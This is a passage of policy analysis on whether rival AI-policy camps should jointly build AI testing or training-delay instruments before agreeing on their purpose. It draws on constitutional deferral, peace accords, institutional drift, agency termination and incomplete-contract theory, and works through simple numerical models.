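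Stix and Maas acknowledged that parties who never explore their differences may not know where their agreement ends, and that it may break suddenly when a new question comes up. An early agreement may also cut short a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which discourages further argument without producing a policy. They recommended sticking to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admitted that proposing such an agreement assumes that AI is urgent and that the underlying dispute cannot be settled soon, and that others might reject either assumption.

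Halt advocates and national-lead advocates are much harder to unite than the two groups Stix and Maas considered. Stix and Maas assumed that both groups wanted responsible and ethical AI policy, and differed mainly over which problems to work on. They also worried that if the groups failed to unite, talk of an AI "arms race" might dominate policy. Many national-lead advocates use that language, so they are among the rivals the alliance was meant to beat.

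The disagreement between advocates of a halt and advocates of a national lead is certainly intractable, so it meets the first condition. The two sides meet the second condition only for some instruments. Both want to know what the newest models can do, and neither wants foreign spies to steal them. But it is harder to name a practical problem that both would solve with a power to delay training.

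The risks are also worse for halt and national-lead advocates. Near-term and long-term scholars might not foresee the question that divides them, but it is already clear that halt and national-lead advocates will split the first time someone proposes using a power to compel. The July statement also risks being vague, because its drafters chose broad support over the concrete measures that Stix and Maas recommend.

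The missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is also a mixed precedent. It lasted thirty years, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Bush administration said it needed defences against missiles from smaller states, and that may well have been its real reason. Even so, the treaty ended as Rawls would expect a modus vivendi to end, after the balance of power between its parties had changed.

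### Constitutions that leave things for later

Constitution drafters have often had to work with opponents whose goals they did not share. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, studied clauses that name a subject but leave the legislature to set the rule later "by law". They checked 981 national constitutions for 120 topics and found at least one such clause in 59% of them. Drafters most often left open who qualifies for citizenship.

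Ginsburg and Dixon explain this with two kinds of cost. *Decision costs* are the time, effort and goodwill that negotiators spend on reaching agreement. *Error costs* arise when a rule turns out to be wrong. Deferral reduces decision costs because it is easier to agree that there should be a rule than to agree on its content. It reduces error costs because a later legislature will know more, and can correct an ordinary law more easily than a constitution.

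Kenya shows that forcing a disputed question can strain an agreement without destroying it. The country's old constitution did not mention abortion, and neither did the first draft of the new one in 2010. Members of parliament then added a strict ban, the expert committee in charge of the draft widened the exceptions, and churches campaigned against the whole constitution. Ginsburg and Dixon think the referendum was arguably much closer than it would have been if the text had not mentioned abortion. The constitution still passed with 67% of the vote.

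Constitutions that defer decisions also seem to last longer. In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each additional "by law" clause is associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement. Constitutions that defer anything contain 3.9 of these clauses on average, which compounds to about an 18% lower risk than for a constitution with none. The model controls for democracy, ethnic division and the lifespan of a country's earlier constitutions. It cannot rule out that politicians who trust each other are both more willing to defer decisions and less likely to replace their constitution.

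Vague wording showed no such link with survival, although Ginsburg and Dixon could measure vagueness only crudely, by how few words a constitution uses per topic. They note that vague wording can leave people arguing about who has the right to decide, whereas a "by law" clause names the legislature. Most drafters also limited what the legislature could do. In a sample of 81 clauses about who may vote, 58 required the legislature to pass a law and 64 put limits on that law. Leaving the use of an AI instrument to whoever happens to control it would be a much looser kind of deferral.

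Even a limited deferral can change whom a policy serves. South Africa's 1996 constitution required the state to help citizens gain access to land on an equitable basis, but left the method to parliament and ministers. They first prioritized poor individual landholders, then shifted support towards larger groups of applicants and black entrepreneurs in farming. Ginsburg and Dixon count this flexibility as a benefit, but note that many supporters of land reform objected to the change.

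Iraq's constitutional drafters deferred some of the most dangerous questions they faced, including the electoral system and much of the division of oil revenue. They were working to a deadline the United States had pushed for, and the main factions had not yet agreed. Parliament did not pass a basic election law until 2009 and had still passed no national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. Meanwhile, the Kurdish region claimed the authority to pass its own oil law. Leaving so much undecided also raised the stakes of each election, which may be one reason politicians then took nine months to form a government. Iraq was also in the middle of a civil war and a foreign occupation, so its parliament might have struggled under any constitution.

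Australia's constitutional drafters guarded against delay by writing temporary rules that applied until parliament replaced them. Parliament took seventeen years to replace the rules on voting procedure, with no practical harm. But a temporary rule favors those who already support it. In Brazil, supporters of a presidential system won their opponents' agreement in 1988 by promising a review after five years, and in 1993 voters kept the presidency. The opponents may have changed their minds, or the existing system may have become hard to replace.

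Negotiators can also misjudge who will be in power later. In the 1990s Taiwan's opposition party pushed for limits on the president, because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It won the presidency in 2000 and was constrained by the controls it had demanded. An AI group that supports a new power because it expects friendly officials to hold it could similarly misjudge, and unfriendly officials could end up holding that power instead.

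Judges sometimes postpone decisions too. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) find that courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia have used delay as part of successful systems of constitutional review. But they warn that delay may only postpone an inevitable conflict.

### Oslo and Good Friday

Two peace agreements of the 1990s show how much can depend on what happens during the delay. In September 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first of the Oslo Accords. It provided for limited Palestinian self-government for five years and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security and borders to later talks on a permanent agreement. It had no provision for what would happen if those talks failed.

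Israel held most of the power during the interim period, and even after later withdrawals it kept full control of about three-fifths of the West Bank. The Oslo Accords said that interim steps should not prejudice the final outcome, but they did not expressly freeze settlement building. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. The new Palestinian Authority ran the main towns and had its own police, so its conduct affected Israeli security, but it could not stop settlement building. Talks at Camp David failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising, the second intifada, began that September.

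Many people think that Israel's control of the interim period ruined the accords, but there are other explanations. Opponents on both sides used violence to wreck them. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, and Hamas suicide bombings early the next year helped Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the accords, narrowly win election. Settlements were also a problem, but they grew under governments of both main Israeli parties, so their growth did not depend on one election. Some people blame the leaders at Camp David. Others think that the two sides' minimum demands on Jerusalem and refugees were never compatible, in which case insisting on a final settlement in 1993 would have produced no accord at all. Nobody can know whether talks would have succeeded without the bombings.

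The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 also left the largest question open, but it specified how voters would decide it. Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted for a united Ireland, and the British government would have to call a vote if such a majority seemed likely. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, could do so for the time being, while nationalists gained a lawful route to a united Ireland. In referendums that May, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement, and 94% in the Republic approved the constitutional changes that went with it.

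The negotiators were much less precise about weapons. The parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums. They left unclear whether Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), could join the government before the IRA disarmed. The IRA therefore controlled the timing, and an independent commission could only verify what the group did. The IRA finished disarming in September 2005, more than five years late. The dispute repeatedly disrupted the new power-sharing government, and one suspension lasted from October 2002 to May 2007.

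This vagueness probably made the agreement possible, but it hurt some of the signatories. David Trimble's Ulster Unionist Party, which had taken the risk of sharing power, lost its lead among unionist voters to the Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement. In 2007 the Democratic Unionists went into government with Sinn Féin.

In Northern Ireland, no side controlled the interim period as Israel did in the West Bank. The British government could suspend the local institutions, but it worked closely with the Irish government, and both unionists and nationalists could block important decisions in the new assembly. This may have helped the agreement last, but so may other factors. The IRA had already declared ceasefires in 1994 and 1997, after years in which neither it nor the British army could win. American diplomats pressed for a deal, and membership of the European Union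 had made the Irish border matter less. The IRA also disarmed after the attacks of September 2001 had made Americans less tolerant of armed groups, and after a murder and a bank robbery had embarrassed Sinn Féin.

The two conflicts differed in far more than the wording of their agreements, so they are weak evidence for any general rule. But halt advocates who agree to defer would have reason to worry, because companies will keep training more capable models in the meantime. National-lead and light-touch advocates lose much less from that delay. To give halt advocates something like the nationalists' route to a vote, an AI agreement would have to specify who could order a stop and what evidence would oblige them to.

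## The case that institutions acquire purposes of their own

An instrument's staff have to work every day, even while the members of the coalition are still deciding what it is for. The worked example of building first and choosing later left this out, because it assumed a government could keep capacity unchanged until the evidence arrived. Sociologists and political scientists doubt this, because they have found that the people who staff an institution, and those who come to depend on it, often develop aims for it that its founders never agreed on.

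Suppose Congress sets up a laboratory to "assess the risks of advanced AI" and says no more, because its supporters disagree about what should follow. The director cannot assess risk in general, so she picks a few things her staff can measure, such as whether a model can find software flaws, and hires people who are good at those tests. She also needs companies to share their models, so she learns which requests they object to and makes fewer of them. After a few years she reports progress to Congress by counting the models tested, and promotes the employees who test the most. If someone then proposes to close the laboratory, or to halt the development that supplies it with models, the staff could lose their careers, suppliers their contracts, and companies a mark of approval that they show to customers. Although nobody has been greedy or dishonest, the laboratory now has a purpose that none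 of its supporters chose, which is to keep testing models.

### Local allies and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The classic study of this process is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods, and produce electricity and fertiliser in a poor region across seven states. Its leaders believed in a "grass roots" approach of working through local institutions. They handed most of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers.

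Selznick called this *co-optation*. A threatened organisation brings outsiders into its policymaking to protect itself, and the outsiders then change the policy. The TVA gained defenders in the region and in Washington while private power companies wanted to destroy it. In return, its agricultural staff took the colleges' side in disputes with other federal agencies. They kept the Soil Conservation Service out of the valley and opposed the Farm Security Administration, which helped tenants and poor farmers. They also persuaded the board to give up a policy of buying wide strips of land around the reservoirs for public use. Black farmers' colleges had almost no part in the fertiliser programme.

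Selznick studied only one agency, and some of what he found may have been intended from the start. Harcourt Morgan, one of the three original directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and always wanted to work through the colleges. The bargain may also have saved the electricity programme, which would mean the founders got much of what they wanted. Still, Congress had not voted to favour richer farmers over poorer ones. It had left the farm programme's aims broad, and the people whose help the TVA needed made them specific.

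An AI testing centre would need help from the companies that own the models. If its mandate did not specify what to test for, those companies would have a good chance of influencing that choice.

### International organisations that outgrow their mandates

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), ask why bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations so often do things that the governments behind them did not plan. They find that these bodies gain independence because people defer to officials who appear to apply impartial rules, and because the officials know things that governments do not. This lets officials define the problems they work on.

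International organizations tend to widen the definitions of their goals. Once "development" included rural development, basic needs and the restructuring of economies, international officials had grounds to advise on monetary policy and family planning. After the Cold War, officials argued that "security" meant the safety of individuals as well as states, so human rights abuses and environmental damage became reasons to intervene. Even a narrow task can grow this way. Officials who train a country's police find that the police need working courts, which need lawyers, who need a code of law.

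Routines can also take the place of goals. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer of the World Bank who noticed that its staff worked out their goals from the data they already collected, rather than choosing goals first and then collecting the data they needed. UN officials came to treat an election as the sign that a peace mission had succeeded, and held elections even where they admitted it was too early. In Bosnia, voters ratified the ethnic separation that the UN had intervened to prevent.

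Staff can also abandon a principle gradually. Before 1980, the UN refugee agency insisted that any return of refugees be safe and voluntary. According to many commentators, its officials then made exceptions, got used to them, and made more, until forced returns became more common.

Barnett and Finnemore think these problems get worse when an organisation has a vague mission, gets little feedback on its performance, and employs people who share one professional training. An AI instrument built before its purpose is agreed would have a deliberately vague mission, and it would probably get little useful feedback. If a body exists to prevent a catastrophe and no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell whether its staff did well or had nothing to prevent.

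These examples illustrate a theory but do not show how often international bodies stray from their original purposes. Powerful governments may have wanted some of the expansion all along. Barnett and Finnemore accept that possibility and say that only close study of each organisation can settle it. Officials also do not always want their organisations to grow, and many at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed expansion.

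### Why early choices are hard to reverse

If an institution strays, its founders could in principle correct it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains why they often find this expensive. By path dependence he means a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive, and makes switching more costly. He borrows four causes from the economist Brian Arthur, who found them in technology, and follows Douglass North in applying them to institutions. All four would apply to an AI testing centre:

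- It is expensive to set up. A government that has paid for secure computers and security clearances gets more from using them again than from starting a different system.
- Its staff learn by doing, so they get better at the tests they already run than at the ones they might have run.
- It becomes more useful as others coordinate with it. If other countries adopt its test format, changing the format means persuading all of them.
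- People adapt to what they expect. Companies that think the tests will stay design their products and contracts around them, and this helps the tests to stay.

Pierson shows the logic with a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Before the first draw, every final share of red is equally likely, and the average is 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red rises to 2/3. If the first three are all red, it holds four red and one blue, and the expected share is 4/5.

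The expected final share always equals the current share, because the next draw leaves the average unchanged. With two red balls out of three, there is a 2/3 chance of moving to three out of four and a 1/3 chance of moving to two out of four:

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3.

Luck alone can therefore produce a lasting lead. The first three draws are all red one time in four, and red then ends with a majority about 94% of the time. Later draws matter much less. In an urn with fifty balls of each colour, a red draw moves red's expected share only from 50% to about 50.5%.

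A group that cares about an instrument's purpose therefore has a reason to insist on it early. Adding three extra red balls to the urn at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 80%. Adding the same three to the urn of a hundred raises it to about 51.5%.

Economists have objected that investors who see a better path will pay to switch to it. Pierson answers that this works for some technologies but poorly for institutions, because nobody can patent a better agency. He also thinks mistakes are harder to correct in politics, because bad agencies seldom lose customers to good ones, politicians rarely look far past the next election, and the rules usually make it easier to block a change than to pass it.

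The urn is a poor model of an institution in several ways. Its draws are random, but people make choices and can foresee bad outcomes. The urn only gains balls, while legislators can cut a budget or abolish an office. The model also leaves out sudden shocks such as a war or a scandal, which can change an institution more in a month than its staff did in ten years. Pierson notes that many social processes probably end in one of two outcomes, whereas the urn can settle at any mixture of colours.

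Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that people now use the term for almost any process where they can claim to find increasing returns. But increasing returns do not always make early steps decisive. A kind of test that improves much faster with use than another may win even after a slow start.

The urn model also can't represent a change of purpose, because a red ball stays red, while an agency can keep its staff, budget and powers and start using them for something else. Pierson's four causes do much more to explain why an instrument would last than what people would use it for.

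### What happens to a vague purpose

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen, distinguishes four kinds of institutional change. *Displacement* replaces old rules with new ones. *Layering* adds new rules on top of old ones. European conservatives, for example, could not dismantle public pensions but added private ones alongside them. In *drift*, the rules stay the same while the world changes. Japan's governing party kept old electoral districts as people moved to the cities, so rural votes came to count for more. *Conversion* turns an existing institution to a new purpose. New leaders of the YMCA, for example, gradually turned it from a religious mission into a general community organisation.

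Mahoney and Thelen predict that the kind of change depends on two conditions. One is whether the institution's defenders can block change, through a single powerful veto or many smaller ones. The other is how much discretion the rules leave to the people who interpret and enforce them.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

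If the founders leave an instrument's purpose vague, its staff and controller have a lot of discretion, so the framework predicts drift or conversion. Which is more likely depends on who can block a new use. Conversion is likely if a president can dismiss the director and no court, board or legislature can stop the president from reinterpreting the mandate. Drift is more likely if every significant decision needs the consent of a commission divided between the parties, because the commission will fail to update the rules as AI changes.

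For example, a law might require tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers later build equally dangerous models with less, opponents of regulation can weaken the law by blocking a new threshold. Halt advocates and most pacing advocates would lose, while light-touch advocates would get much of what they wanted without having to repeal the law. Strong vetoes therefore expose a halt advocate to this danger even though they protect her against the other.

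The prediction is rough, because Mahoney and Thelen describe tendencies drawn from historical cases and their categories sometimes overlap. For example, they treat it as drift that the American workplace safety agency has enforced the same laws strictly under some presidents and laxly under others. But a president who deliberately stops enforcing a law is doing something close to conversion. The framework is therefore a better guide to whether a vague instrument will change than to how it will change.

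Two of their cases show that vagueness can favour either side. The US Congress nearly rejected the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, and its supporters got it through only by accepting a very weak version. The Commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly enough to produce one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. In France, a Socialist government passed labour laws in the early 1980s to strengthen trade unions, but the laws were a compromise within a broad coalition and some passages were ambiguous. Employers used the ambiguities to set up workplace bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

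The French case should worry anyone in an AI coalition. The supporters of those laws agreed on much more than halt advocates and national-lead advocates do, yet their opponents still exploited their disagreements. The commission of 1964, on the other hand, is a warning to light-touch advocates who accept a weak testing agency because it has no real powers.

### Testers, auditors and contractors

An institution can also gain a *constituency* of groups that benefit from it and defend it, which may include former opponents. Mahoney and Thelen describe how German unions opposed a system of training inside companies in the late nineteenth century. As more of their members qualified through it, the unions stopped trying to get rid of it and began trying to control it.

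AI companies might change in a similar way. Within a few years, a company that fought mandatory testing will have hired people to comply with it, and may notice that the cost burdens smaller rivals more. It would then have a reason to defend the tests even if they no longer measured anything important. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has warned about a version of this "moat."

Auditors as a group can be expected to favour continued AI development under inspection, because their income would depend on it. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, so people will soon be earning a living this way. Both a return to no oversight and a long halt to training would remove much of this work, although a halt would still require inspectors to check that companies were complying. If the companies also choose and pay the auditors, each auditor has a reason not to be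 stricter than the others.

Contractors who make chip-tracking devices or secure data centres would probably care less about the purpose, because the same device can help enforce an export ban for national-lead advocates or a treaty for halt advocates. Its maker would want governments to require more devices and would have little reason to care why. Such firms could make an instrument hard to cancel even if they didn't push it towards anyone's goals.

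The staff of a testing body may push in the opposite direction from auditors. Barnett and Finnemore stress that professional training shapes what people value as well as what they know. A government that needs experts on catastrophic risk will find many of them in organisations whose staff already fear a catastrophe, and these experts may be more cautious than the legislators who funded the body. If it hires mostly from AI companies, it may get people who are less worried about the risk. AI auditing and testing are too new for anyone to know how strong these pressures will be, so all of this is inferred from people's incentives.

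The worked example gives a rough idea of how much value an instrument loses when its staff are biased. When the evidence was right 80% of the time, the instrument was worth 7.2. If its staff lean towards alarm, catching 95% of real dangers but also raising an alarm in half the cases without danger, it is worth 0.3 × 0.95 × 50 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 5.25. If they lean towards reassurance, catching only 40% of real dangers and raising a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, it is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 − 2 = 3.3. Either bias makes the instrument much less valuable, but on these invented numbers the government should still build it, so an institution with aims of its own may still be better than none.

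### Early rules and early capacity

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build capacity now and hold back on detailed rules while they do so. One of their reasons is that regulatory regimes are stickier and "more path-dependent than you might expect".

High set-up costs help make institutions hard to change. A government that has spent five years recruiting specialists and negotiating access to models will not want to start again, even if it picked the wrong specialists. Anyone who cites path dependence as a reason not to make rules early needs to explain why it isn't also a reason not to build capacity early.

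Winter and Bullock could answer that building capacity commits a government to much less than passing a law does. A law with a fixed threshold binds companies until the legislature changes it, while a team of experts can turn to a new danger next month. The experts themselves can largely do this, but their equipment, their agreements with companies and the tests on which they have built their careers are harder to redirect. Staff at a centre set up to look for biological weapons knowledge may be slow to notice that automated AI research has become the bigger problem.

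A better answer is that waiting also constrains later choices. If the government has no testers, the companies and the evaluators they choose will develop the methods, and officials who arrive later will probably have to adopt them. Path dependence is therefore not a general reason to wait, because someone will make the early choices anyway. But anyone who gives this answer has to accept that early capacity favours some later choices over others, so the people who decide what a testing centre measures first also decide part of its purpose.

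### How often agencies die

This argument would matter less if governments could easily abolish institutions that had gone wrong. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of that period, which challenges the common assumption that governments cannot easily do this. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier study counted only 27 endings among 421 agencies, but it left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973.

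Politics explains many of the endings. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. The risk more than tripled when one party had held both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party later held both. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up on its own.

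This is good evidence against the idea that an AI agency, once built, is permanent, but weaker evidence that governments can correct an agency whose purpose has drifted. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it lost its name, its place in the government and its old set of functions, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. (A new name alone does not count, so renaming the AI Safety Institute as CAISI would not by itself qualify.) For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis agrees with the common view that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. His figures may therefore offer some reassurance about an agency's staff, but much less about its powers.

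Whether an agency is abolished also depends heavily on who dislikes it. If new governments abolish what their opponents built, the agencies most likely to survive are those that learn to please both parties, which may not be those that kept to their original purpose. Lewis's data exclude advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so his rates may not apply to a small testing centre inside a larger department.

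Politicians may keep even a disappointing agency for its option value, the same reason planners preserve wild land. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that ending an agency is irreversible and replacing it is costly. A government that is unsure whether its testing centre is useless or merely unlucky therefore has a reason to wait and learn more. Option value then supports keeping the centre as well as building it, and the delay gives its staff and allies more time to entrench themselves.

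Some people want an institution that is hard to abolish. MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last for decades, and it could not if each new government were free to abolish the body that enforced it. Pacing advocates have a milder version of the same problem, since an agency expected to disappear after the next election cannot recruit well or make credible agreements with foreign governments. Legislators can help by creating the body in statute and limiting the president's control over it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies insulated in this way last longer.

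Insulation is risky for a coalition that has not agreed on a purpose, because it protects whatever the institution turns into. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of American Social Security. Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions towards their own pensions, partly so that populist politicians could not expand the programme recklessly. Decades later the populists had gone, and the contributions made the programme harder for conservatives to cut.

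## The case that whoever controls an instrument sets its purpose

Staff can change an institution's purpose over many years, but a president with authority over them may be able to change it with one order. Contract economists have explained why this kind of authority matters most when an agreement leaves something out.

### Who decides what a contract leaves out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract that covers everything. It divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract names, and *residual rights of control*, which are all the others and belong to the asset's owner. In its simplest example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract does not mention one, the owner of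 the printing press decides whether it happens.

An agreement to build an AI instrument without settling its purpose is also an incomplete contract. Suppose Congress gives the White House the power to delay training runs "to address emerging risks". The president would then decide which risks count, whose training to delay and for how long. Advocates of a halt and advocates of a national lead may both have voted for the power, but neither group would have a right to direct its use.

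A public official has less freedom than the owner of a printing press, who can do anything with it that the law and her contracts do not forbid. An American agency can do only what a statute authorises, and a court can stop it from going further. If a statute does not mention training runs, perhaps nobody may use it to delay them. The controller therefore has discretion only within the authority that legislators grant, and has more of it when their wording is vaguer.

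Grossman and Hart also assume that the parties can renegotiate at no cost once they see what has happened. The publisher then gets the second print run whenever it is worth printing, and owning the press only lets the printer charge more for it. Political bargaining is harder. A halt advocate has little to offer a president in exchange for stopping a training run, and no payment would compensate the advocate for a run she thinks could kill everyone. In politics, the controller's wishes are therefore more likely to decide what happens, as well as who gains.

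Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot make a binding promise to use residual rights only when everyone would benefit, because these are by definition the rights that nobody could specify in advance.

People who fear how a future controller will use an instrument may invest less in it, which can make it worse before anyone has misused it. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that could save money by building next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant may need coal with little ash, which the contract did not specify, and the mine can charge a high price because the plant has no other supplier nearby. If the plant's owners expect this, they may instead build at an equal distance from several mines, even though transport will cost more. Similarly, experts who distrust the next president may decline to join a testing centre, and companies may show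 it as little as they can.

### Building for an unknown controller

The earlier example of building first and choosing later had a single government making every decision. Suppose instead that a group must decide whether to support an instrument without knowing who will control it. On the earlier figures, the instrument costs *c* = 2 to build and is worth *G* = 0.3 × 50 = 15 to the group, before that cost, if the controller shares its ends. If the controller does not share the group's ends, the group loses *L*. With a chance *q* of a friendly controller, building pays if

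*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *c*, which means *q* > (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*).

| Loss under a hostile controller (*L*) | Chance of a friendly controller needed | Value of building at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.675 | −7 |

The single government could count on the instrument being worth 13. A group with an even chance of a friendly controller can expect less than half of that, even if a hostile controller would do the group no harm. If a hostile controller could leave the group worse off by 25, the group should refuse unless it is fairly confident that the controller will be friendly.

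### When rivals can both gain

A coalition needs more than one group to agree. Suppose two groups want opposite things, both have the payoffs above, and the controller will side with one of them. If the first group's chance of a friendly controller is *q*, the second group's chance is 1 − *q*. Both chances must exceed the figure in the table for both groups to gain, which is possible only if that figure is below one half. This requires *L* < *G* − 2*c*, so *L* must be below 11 here.

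If *L* is 5, both groups gain as long as the first group's chance is between 35% and 65%. If *L* is 25, each group needs a chance above 67.5%, which they cannot both have.

Both groups may vote for the instrument anyway. If each believes it has a 70% chance of a friendly controller, each expects to gain 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 25 − 2 = 1. These beliefs can't both be right, and if the true odds are even, each group would lose 7 on average.

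Decision theorists call this *spurious unanimity*. In an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two men both prefer a duel to no duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They agree to fight because their opposite beliefs about who will win offset their opposite wishes. Mongin (2017) stresses that each person may have thought carefully and have good reasons. The problem comes from how their reasons differ.

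*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test for telling such agreements from real mutual gains. Everyone must prefer the deal, and there must be a single belief that would justify the deal for each of them if they all held it. In the example, an instrument with *L* = 5 passes because both groups would still want it if they thought the odds were even. One with *L* = 25 fails because no shared estimate would lead both groups to support it.

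People can also all withhold support for conflicting reasons, which makes their unanimity spurious. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that this can happen even when they consider the same range of beliefs possible, because each person may have a different belief from that range in mind. Advocates of a halt and advocates of a national lead could both reject a useful testing centre because each group imagines the other running it.

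Members of an AI coalition could agree on an instrument because some of them wrongly predict how it will be used. Halt advocates may expect growing public alarm to lead voters to elect a government that agrees with them, while national-lead advocates may expect any president to put competition with China first. Both could then support a power to delay training, each expecting it to be used their way. Taiwan's opposition party made a similar mistake when it demanded limits on a presidency it went on to win.

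The limit of 11 applies to two groups. If there were four, each contributing 2, and the controller could favour only one, they could all gain only if *L* were below about 2.3. But the four groups in AI policy overlap. A controller who delays a training run for three months might satisfy many pacing advocates and some halt advocates, so the true limit is probably between 2.3 and 11. There may be no limit on *L* for an instrument that every likely controller would use in much the same way.

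### How much a hostile controller could do

A hostile controller can usually do less damage with a power to gather information than with a power to compel. The head of a testing laboratory could bury bad results or choose tests that every model passes. Halt advocates would lose a source of evidence, but they could still cite results already published and ask outside researchers for more. But a president with the power to delay training could hold back one company and exempt its rival, and both would have to comply.

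But some information is dangerous in the wrong hands. A laboratory that learns which models are best at breaking into computers also learns which ones a government could use as weapons. A system for tracking chips could show officials what others, including their political opponents, are training. For instruments like these, *L* could be nearly as large as for a power to compel.

The loss also varies between groups. A light-touch advocate has a lot to fear from a power to delay training, because a hostile controller might use it often. A halt advocate may have less to fear, since a controller who never used it would leave her roughly where she is now. She would worry mainly about a controller who made dangerous training runs look safe by approving them. If her *L* is 5 and the light-touch advocate's is 25, she needs a 35% chance of getting the controller she wants and he needs a 67.5% chance.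 These add up to slightly more than 100%, so no estimate they share would lead both to support the instrument. If her *L* is 0, both could support it, but only if they agree that his chance is between 67.5% and 87%.

The relevant loss is how much worse a hostile controller would make things than if the group had refused to build the instrument. Some hostile controllers would have built it themselves. If 80% of hostile controllers would have done so in time to cause the same harm, refusing prevents only a fifth of the loss. An *L* of 25 then falls to 5, and the chance the group needs falls from 67.5% to 35%. This is a serious point in favour of deferral in the United States, where officials needed no new power to restrict Anthropic's models.

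But a friendly controller might also have built the instrument later, which would reduce the gain from building it now. If a friendly controller would have had an even chance of finishing in time, *G* falls from 15 to 7.5, leaving aside the cost of building later. With *L* at 5, the group now needs a 56% chance of a friendly controller.

The case for building an instrument now and the worry about who will inherit it both depend on how long it takes to build. If it takes years, as Winter and Bullock expect, a hostile president who inherits a working institution avoids that delay. A build time of only a few months would give less reason to worry about who inherits the instrument, but also less reason to build it now.

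### Governments that build for their successors

Governments face the same choice when they set up a tax office that their opponents may one day run. *The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) models this choice with two groups and two periods. In the first period, the group in power can invest in fiscal capacity, which sets the highest tax rate the state can collect, and in legal capacity, which sets how well it can enforce property rights and loans. Both carry over in full to the second period, when either group may hold power, with a probability that everyone knows in advance. Whichever group then governs sets taxes and spending as it likes within the limits it inherited, and cares more about its own members than about the other group.

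The value of public goods such as defence also changes between periods. When it is high, as in a war, any government taxes everyone to the limit and spends the money on defence, so both groups gain from fiscal capacity whoever rules. When it is low, the government taxes its rivals as heavily as it can and gives the money to its own supporters. Whether a government gains from building a tax office therefore depends partly on whether there will be a war and partly on whether it will still be in power.

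Suppose, for simplicity, that the groups are equally large and rich, and each government cares only about its own group. In a war, an extra dollar of tax per person buys defence worth $3 to each person, a net gain of $2. In peacetime, it leaves each member of the ruling group $1 better off and each member of the other group $1 worse off. A government with a one-in-four chance of staying in power expects its group to lose 50 cents per member in peacetime, so it should invest only if it thinks the chance of war is above 20%. If it is certain to lose power, it should invest only if that chance is above a third. If it has at least a 50% chance of staying in power, it should invest however small the chance of war.

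In the full model, Besley and Persson find that governments invest more when they expect a greater need for public goods and when they are more likely to keep power. Governments also invest more when the political system makes rulers give more weight to their opponents' interests, provided that each group's shares of wealth and political power roughly match its share of the population. In the extreme case where rulers never find public goods worth providing and both groups fear that their rivals will soon tax them, neither group invests in fiscal capacity. A government that feels secure can build more capacity than the whole population would want, because it expects to use it for its own supporters.

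Even when neither group will invest in fiscal capacity, one or both may invest in legal capacity. In the model, every government enforces property rights fully for both groups, because weaker enforcement would shrink the income it can tax. Legal capacity therefore has a low *L*, much like a laboratory that publishes its test results, while fiscal capacity is closer to a power to compel. Legal capacity does not always have a low *L*, however. Besley and Persson mention a variant in which rulers who cannot collect much tax deny their opponents full legal protection to keep their labour cheap.

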